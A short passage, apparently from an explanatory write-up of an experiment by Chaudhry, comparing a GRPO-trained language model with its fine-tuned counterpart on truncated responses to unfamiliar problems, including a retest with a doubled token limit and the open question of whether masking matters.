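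Many of the truncated responses to unfamiliar problems seem to have been sound. Chaudhry retested some models with twice the token limit, always choosing the most likely next token, which comes close to continuing each truncated response from where it stopped. On unfamiliar problems, the lead of the GRPO model in the fifth row over its fine-tuned counterpart grew from 3.0 points to 11.5. If the fine-tuned model didn't get worse with more tokens, at least about a quarter of the GRPO model's truncated responses went on to reach the right answer. This estimate is rough because rerunning the same model on another machine could move these scores by up to five points.

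With the token limit doubled, the GRPO model's runs still hit it on 11% to 31% of unfamiliar problems. These models trained without masking, so a developer who sees similar failures can't assume that masking caused them. Chaudhry didn't run a masked version, so the experiment doesn't show whether masking would have made the truncation better or worse.
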